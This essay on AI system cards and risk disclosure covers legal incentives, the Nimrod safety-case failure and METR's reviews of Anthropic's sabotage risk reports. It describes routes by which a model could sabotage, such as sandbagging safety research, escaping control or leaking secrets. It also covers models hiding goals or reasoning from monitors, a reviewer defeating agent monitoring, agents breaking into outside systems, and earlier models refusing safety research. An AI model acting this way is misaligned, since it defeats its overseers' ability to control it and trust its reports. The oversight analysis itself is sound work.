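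Earlier suits concern harm to users. One alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, and OpenAI then took steps that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found encouraging, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a complaint of more than 80 pages. The ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

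In a complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The Attorney General makes the allegations about OpenAI's public statements "upon personal knowledge", but those about other matters only on "information and belief", a weaker basis. Published statements are easier for an opponent to use than private ones because the opponent can quote them without a leak or a court order.

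### Two opposite incentives

A developer that finds a fault in its model can lose a lawsuit whether or not it discloses the fault. If it doesn't mention the fault, a customer can argue that it failed to warn them, as Diana Levine did about the drug Phenergan. That risk encourages disclosure, but developers also have a reason to hold back, because an injured person can use a precise description of the fault to argue that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

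Together, these fears can lead to vague text. Suppose a developer finds that its agent breaks into outside systems in 1 of every 200 long tasks. The developer can say nothing, warn that "the agent may sometimes act unexpectedly", or publish the result. Losing a lawsuit would cost it $10 million, and it could lose on at most one of the two grounds. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Says nothing | Gives the vague warning | Publishes the result |
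|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing because it failed to warn | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing because it knew | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected cost of lawsuits | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Expected penalty for an incomplete or misleading report | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Total | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | $0.6 million |

If a developer considers only lawsuits, a vague warning is the safest choice. It gives the developer some protection against claims that it gave no warning, and the developer admits less than it would by reporting the measured result. A company could therefore publish boilerplate even when its staff know exactly what went wrong.

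A disclosure law can make it cheaper for a developer to publish a specific result than a vague warning. In the example, the vague warning carries a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of up to $1 million, which is enough to make the specific result the cheapest choice. With slightly different figures, it wouldn't be. The state laws also cover only catastrophic risks, so they would not give a developer the same incentive to be specific about the danger of a chatbot encouraging one person's self-harm.

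A ban on misleading statements could backfire if developers were free to stay silent, because they could avoid the penalty by writing less. The state laws reduce this problem by also requiring summaries of the risk assessments and their results. But developers still have much control over which assessments they run, and they can't disclose faults they never looked for. Skipping an assessment may be worse than publishing a long card, because neither readers nor the developer's own staff learn what it would have found.

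A developer also takes a risk by leaving internal results out of its system card, because investigators may find them. California subpoenaed information from OpenAI on 30 September, and within seven weeks the difference between the 80 incidents and the 27 had become part of the state's case. A developer that expects this kind of investigation has less reason to omit the results.

### Risk sections for investors

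Developers that sell shares to the public must also describe risks in securities filings. A system card mainly covers harm to people, while the risk section of a filing covers how shareholders could lose money. For the agent in the example, the card might give a failure rate of 1 in 200, while the filing might warn that security incidents could lead to lawsuits and damage the company's reputation.

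A developer preparing to list its shares also has less legal protection for its forecasts than an established company, because the 1995 safe harbour doesn't cover those made in connection with a first public share offering.

Publishing both documents also lets readers compare them. If a developer warned investors that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems when it had already disclosed in its system card that they had done so, shareholders could argue that the warning was misleading. Facebook's investors made this kind of argument after the company warned that its users' data might be misused. A developer can avoid the mismatch by making the filing more specific or the card vaguer.

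## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

The British Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, to help the people responsible for the aircraft find and fix dangerous faults. The ministry had no shareholders to warn or product to sell. The safety case was finished in March 2005, but it missed the fault that destroyed a Nimrod about 18 months later.

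On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

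### The fire hazard

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could restart engines they had shut down in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, according to SPE, an engineers' society. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added a supplementary cooling system in about 1979, and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought each of these changes played a crucial part in the accident. Most likely, fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched the duct, which could reach about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't get to that part of the aircraft, and it had no fire suppression system.

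Haddon-Cave was uncertain where the fuel came from, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and the safety case had already listed the duct as hazard H73. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). This is partly right, because most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash.

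### How three organisations produced the document

Work on the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases and a project team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

| Stage | What happened |
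|---|---|
| Phases 1 and 2 | BAE Systems listed the hazards but left 40 per cent "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was both. |
| Handover meetings, 2004 | BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were in this state. |
| Approval of BAE Systems' work | The ministry's team signed it off without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. |
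| Phase 3 | The ministry's team rated the remaining hazards itself, and called H73 "Tolerable". |

The ministry was paying for a search for hazards, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the safety case's authors gathered old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety. None of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

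George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had led his team to miss a chance to identify the fault (Army Technology). At a meeting in August 2004, the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Three months later, while the safety case was still unfinished, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured, but nobody considered what this meant for the safety case.

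The team also had other demands on its time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years while supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Baber said he had felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team leaders' failures but did not excuse them.

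### Why military safety cases were so long

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, beginning with excessive length. One cause he gives is that project teams paid outside consultants to write the documents, and the consultants often used bulk to justify their invoices and give a report "thud factor". This cause is absent from the usual complaints about system cards.

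Safety cases also grew for more legitimate reasons. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid point out in *Safety Case Development* that systems had become more complex and closely integrated, and that standards required more detailed analysis.

Many people wrote safety cases only to satisfy the regulations, using the same format each time. Auditors paid more attention to whether the writers had followed the process than to whether the analysis was right. Minor hazards received as much space as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, the writers relied on the original designs and ignored decades of wear.

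The most damaging habit was assuming the conclusion from the start. People working on the Nimrod safety case widely believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fault had a 1 in 50 chance of destroying an aircraft each year, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) of going 30 years without a loss. The permanent refuelling equipment had also been in place for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began.

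Similar criticisms had come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001. Cullen thought a safety case needn't contain every detail of the risk assessment, as long as it identified the methods used and showed where to find the rest.

### Whether a shorter document would have helped

At the handover in 2004, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified. At least one, H73, was both, so between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards needed more work. BAE Systems could have summarized this in one line on the first page, and anyone who read it would have known that the job wasn't finished.

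By March 2005, the ministry's team had rated H73 "Tolerable", so an accurate one-page summary of the finished safety case would have repeated the mistake. It might also have falsely reassured people who would never have opened the full reports.

The safety case was therefore long mainly because the ministry and its contractors treated it as a paperwork exercise, which also made it less likely that anyone would examine the duct properly. The length may have discouraged some readers, but it is a poor excuse for QinetiQ, whose job was to check the work. QinetiQ was willing to approve reports it hadn't read, so it might not have examined a short one carefully either.

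### Risk cases in place of safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases". Each type of aircraft would have one Risk Case, backed by a single register of risks. The documents would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing them.

The military standard required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". He also proposed replacing this with a risk case, defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). An author working to the new definition can admit that a risk remains, and has to explain what is being done about it.

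Writing the document in-house would not have been enough to save XV230. In his speech, Haddon-Cave describes the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced", but in the review he attributes the third phase to the ministry's own team, which gave H73 its fatal rating. Involving the engineers at Kinloss seems more promising because they knew how the aircraft behaved in practice. But they might also have missed the danger, since fuel leaks had happened for decades and had come to seem normal.

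The ministry first tried to do better with a second Nimrod safety case. Consultancy fees for it came to more than £3 million, roughly seven times the cost of the original, according to Human Factors 101.

Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, later adopted some of Haddon-Cave's ideas. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which dates from 2018 or later, distinguishes the full safety case from a concise report that summarises it at a particular time. But the manual keeps the name "safety case" and still defines it as an argument that a system "is safe". The regulator also acknowledges that safety cases had too often been "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

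### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts safety cases themselves as well as the way people use them. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) discusses how regulators decide that a system is acceptably safe and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, among the main problems she sees in safety cases.

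An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for successful tests and years without accidents, and may stop after finding enough of them, while one who has to work out how it could catch fire is more likely to start with places where fuel is close to something hot. A participant in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, explained that Leveson is also concerned that the regulator may adopt the point of view of the safety case's author instead of challenging it.

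In the same thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who check designs in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from it too. A post in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author had seen no sign of systematic bias. These are useful observations from people who know the work, but they are informal, and someone who shares a bias would have trouble noticing it.

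Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept more of the criticism. They find the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the idea that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. The Nimrod's safety case was an extreme example of a late one, as work on it began more than 31 years after the first aircraft entered service. By then, finding a serious fault would have meant changing or grounding aircraft that the RAF was using.

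According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. If so, someone other than the author has to look for faults. The Nimrod safety case nominally had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, to do this. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the Ministry of Defence's team failed to properly appoint a separate safety adviser to audit the work. This left nobody with a clear duty to find faults, so QinetiQ's independence was of little value.

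### Why safety work accumulates

Unnecessary documents can stay in use for years even when nobody defends them. In 2018, Rae, Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work itself safer. Notes for a podcast with Drew Rae, *What is safety clutter?*, list several kinds, including activities that duplicate each other and rules applied too generally, as when office staff fill in a form designed for a building site.

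Clutter accumulates because adding safety work is easier than removing it. In the organisations the researchers studied, nobody had to provide evidence before adding an activity, while removing one was harder (myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*). Suppose a weekly form takes each of 200 mechanics six minutes. That adds up to 20 hours a week, or 1,000 hours in a 50-week year, but each mechanic loses too little time to complain about. A manager who abolishes the form gets little credit for saving those hours and could be blamed for the next accident.

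Attempts to simplify can make things worse. If a company replaced five specific forms with one general form, everyone would have to answer questions that apply only to other people's work. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* reports that construction companies are reluctant to remove anything despite concerns about bloated safety systems. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a check that has found nothing in ten years could be useless or could be there to prevent a very rare accident.

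The Nimrod safety case resembled clutter in that it used up money and attention without making the aircraft safer. But an organisation can drop true clutter and lose nothing, whereas the ministry needed someone to do this analysis properly. Abolishing the safety case would have left hazard H73 just as dangerous. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

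### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The best financial evidence for safety cases comes from North Sea oil. In 1988, an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and Britain required safety cases for offshore installations from 1992. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a risk-management company, that the accident losses avoided were more than twice the total cost. The estimate counts only insured losses, so the full benefit could be larger.

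However, the estimate compares actual losses with those expected from past accidents. Companies probably made other safety improvements after Piper Alpha, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the safety cases. If the earlier losses include a rare disaster, luck could also explain part of the improvement. For example, if such a disaster has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without one, even if nobody changes anything.

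Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulatory oversight. Researchers also haven't found a reliable way to measure how convincing a particular safety case is. Some propose calculating a numerical level of confidence in its conclusion, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that these calculations give trustworthy results. Proponents usually support the calculations with a plausible worked example instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

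The Nimrod case can't show whether safety cases prevent accidents either. Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case because it had crashed, and nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case prevents a fire. He still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Habli and colleagues point out that the same question applies to any safety activity, and that nobody has answered it for most of them. Researchers could learn more by comparing accident rates at similar sites where only some operators had to write safety cases, but major accidents are so rare that the comparison would probably need many sites and many years.

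## AI safety cases and risk reports under outside review

QinetiQ signed off reports for the Nimrod safety case without reading them. METR, by contrast, has reviewed all or part of three Anthropic reports claim by claim and published its disagreements. It found many weak arguments and two factual mistakes. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, though it thought the evidence in one report was inadequate.

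### How Anthropic built its argument

Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025 as practice for more capable models that would need one under its policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they knew of no similar document from another leading developer. The report covers sabotage, which Anthropic (2025) defines as harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument takes up about 42 pages, and the appendix at least another 27.

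The top claim is that Claude Opus 4 poses a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. Three narrower claims support it.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Test results, everyday mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, and similar weaknesses in earlier models | Agrees |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks | Three tests of covert sabotage, and experience with earlier models | Mostly agrees |
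| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | More than a dozen kinds of alignment test, hundreds of hours of human testing, and monitoring | Mostly agrees |

After each claim, Anthropic considers whether the model could have produced the evidence by deceiving its testers.

Even if all three claims are true, they don't rule out every kind of sabotage. A model that fails at long, complicated tasks could still do damage in one simple step. Anthropic therefore examines nine possible routes to a catastrophe. For each, it rates how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, and how much protection there is. Here are three of the nine.

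| Route | Misbehaviour required | Protection from the model's lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Frequent but simple | Strong | Weak |
| Escaping the company's control and operating independently | Rare but complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Rare and simple | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic was least able to rule out a leak, though it considered this the route furthest from direct catastrophe. Part of its evidence is a small test in which the model found signs of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 110 runs (11 scenarios, ten runs each). But if the runs were independent, a model that leaked 1 per cent of the time would still have a 33 per cent chance (0.99¹¹⁰) of producing that result. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods are far from ruling out rare cases.

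Someone with little time can use the report's table of routes to find the ones with the weakest protection and read those pages first. That only helps if the ratings are right, and Anthropic assigned them itself. The company didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because it thought it understood the routes too poorly to agree on a number.

### What METR saw and disputed

The table covers three METR reviews: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion.

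| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of review | 20 August to 26 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Private material METR saw | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, monitoring results, material from the previous review |
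| Redactions | Small ones, on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages | None for METR to assess, but much of the evidence was private |
| Main dispute | Could the model hide bad motives without writing them down? | Would the alignment tests catch hidden goals, and what limits the model's abilities? | Can a survey of 16 employees rule out a dangerous ability? |
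| Effect on the text | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | Revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR expected a correction to remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

METR thought the redactions in the pilot report were justified. It also accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, with two reservations. It would have changed the stated reason for one, and it thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. METR's review is useful to readers because they can see that a passage is missing but can't judge whether it matters.

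Anthropic's argument relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. If training had discouraged the model from writing down harmful thoughts, innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of innocent motives. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that it might not have been, which was the most valuable discovery of the review.

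Anthropic revised parts of the report and blamed the mistake on internal miscommunication. It had already moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and it says working with METR helped speed up some of the changes. The public couldn't have found the mistake by reading the report, however short or well organised it was, because the company itself had the facts wrong.

### A survey with one answer miscounted

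The section on automated research shows how weak evidence can look strong in a summary. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

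The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 2 per cent would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. The answers therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low, as Anthropic needed to do.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave less sceptical answers about whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the 16 believed it did. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

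METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with only those five was also a problem, because it wouldn't have revealed whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in a way that made the model look less capable.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Someone who reads only that METR "agrees" would not know that the report had failed to establish the conclusion.

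The earlier review of Opus 4.6 has a similar problem. METR was more confident that the risk of sabotage was very low partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model in use, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

### Reviewing a report and testing a model

METR tests what AI models do and also reviews whether developers' evidence supports their claims. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately from its reviews of companies' risk assessments.

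Listing outside organisations in a report can make it unclear whether they tested a model or reviewed the report itself. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in tests that earlier models often refused to help with AI safety research, but this doesn't mean the institute checked the report's argument. The company Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic let METR ask Apollo about its observations, but it was METR that reviewed the report.

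Tests can reveal weaknesses that a reviewer would have trouble finding in a document. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and defeated it with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. A reader of a risk report might learn only that Anthropic had monitors and considered them moderately effective.

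But a test doesn't show whether the developer drew the right conclusion from it. METR could have tested Opus 4.6 for months without discovering that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer.

An outside body can also write the risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR chose the questions, so the companies had less control over which subjects the report covered, though they still had to provide much of the information.

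### What a reviewer can't do

Reviewers usually see confidential material only because the developer lets them. In the pilot, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power it had effectively used for different models. To check for misrepresentation, METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, but it managed to interview only one. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. But one person's knowledge is a limited check on a company's account, and a developer determined to mislead a reviewer could probably do so.

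Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could also check each METR review for sensitive information and, for the two 2026 reviews, veto publication. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review, METR reworded one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review, and the third review had no redactions.

A veto matters most for reviews that readers never see, so those three cases can't show that the veto is harmless. Anthropic reduced the problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would notice if the review never appeared. METR wants to limit future publication checks to redactions.

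A reviewer that wants to see a developer's next report has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. This doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic, whose evidence it called inadequate in the summary of its review. A smaller or less well-known reviewer might find such criticism harder to make.

Time also limits outside review. The three reviews took 67, 21 and 52 days, while Anthropic's policy now gives formal outside reviewers 30 days. By the time METR published its review of the February section on 8 May, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

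### Text written to satisfy reviewers

Outside review can make a report longer. METR often asked for more detail or a fuller explanation, and an author who expects such comments may explain everything in advance, much as companies add text to documents to guard against lawsuits. If 20 comments each added 150 words, the report would grow by 3,000 words, or about 12 minutes of reading.

A good reviewer can also help an author shorten a report. METR told Anthropic that Opus 4's vulnerability to manipulation was barely any evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. It also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results could change the conclusion. Two of the minor issues that disappeared from the Opus 4.6 review were sentences with no reasoning behind them, which Anthropic could have fixed by adding the reasoning or deleting the sentences.

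Some improvements from outside review never reach the published report. METR dropped several objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic answered them privately, but those answers did not appear in the report. Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in other experiments. Readers learned about the problems only because METR included them in its review.

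The Opus 4.6 report had 53 pages, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), and METR's updated review adds another 23. The review makes up for much of the extra length with three pages of tables, where METR rates the reasoning and evidence for each main claim and says whether it agrees. A reader can quickly see, for example, that METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers.

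Reviewers should disclose their own working conditions too. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record that puts an AI evaluation in context. METR already discloses some of this in its appendices, which give the dates, the private material it saw and Anthropic's rights over publication.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

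OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

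Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

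OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what it shares even with a reviewer, and METR accepted Anthropic's redactions. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make later reviews less informative. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the case have discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may now give a reviewer only what a manager has approved. Written rules on what staff can tell an approved reviewer would help and would also protect the company's secrets.

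### Audits that a developer can't decline

Anthropic chose to have all three METR reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Trust had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August 2026 report.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so those covered by the law won't be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting reviewers. The audits could still achieve little if the auditor sees only selected evidence or has no clear duty to look for faults, as happened with the Nimrod.

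An annual audit can't check every system card before release. Anthropic, for example, published at least five between June and September 2026. An auditor who comes once a year could do more good by examining the company's procedures, such as how it decides which tests to run, who can delay a release and what it leaves out of the public version.

### Whether system cards will get worse

Some people who follow AI safety expect system cards to get worse by default. Their argument has several parts:

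- **Less time:** If AI progress speeds up, outsiders will have less time to examine a card before the risks it describes could materialise. Developers may also test earlier versions of a model instead of the one they release.
- **Poor automation:** Staff won't rely on AI to write a card while it is obviously bad at the job, and they can safely rely on it once it is very good. Quality could fall in between, when AI is only just good enough for people to trust it.
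- **More secrets:** Developers will have more valuable research to protect, so more of their evidence will be private.
- **Stronger reasons to mislead:** As models become more dangerous, an honest card becomes more likely to prompt a government to intervene. A developer that wants to continue then has more to gain from understating the risk.

The last of these is the most serious, because more time or better software wouldn't remove the incentive.

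Other changes could improve these disclosures. AI could repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than human staff can. Developers may put more effort into their cards as the stakes rise, and governments, rivals and the public will have more reason to check them.

The evidence so far is mixed. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the change that later appeared in the Fable 5.1 card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, was surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic chose to reveal. A company trying to hide its risks would probably have left much of this out.

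However, Anthropic had also changed one of its thresholds. The Next Web reports that the threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give dangerous people significant help but don't meet the new threshold, which suggests that they might have met the old one. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a developer that writes its own thresholds can change them when a model gets close, and a reader who sees only the conclusion won't notice.

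People who expect system cards to get worse want outsiders to examine them more closely. Outsiders can check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence and ask the people who designed a test how they interpret the results. SecureBio's advice on its virology test shows why this is useful, since the harder version revealed progress that readers of OpenAI's o3 card couldn't see. Critics could also keep a public list of the most important improvements and send it to the staff who write the cards.

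But criticism could make disclosure worse if it falls mainly on the companies that publish the most. A developer that admits a mistake in training gives critics something specific to attack, while a rival that made the same mistake and said nothing escapes attention. If a poor card brings more hostility than no card, the safest choice is to publish nothing. Critics can reduce this danger by questioning the rivals too. Someone who criticises Anthropic for miscounting one answer in its survey, for instance, could also ask other developers what evidence they have on the same question and whether METR can see it.
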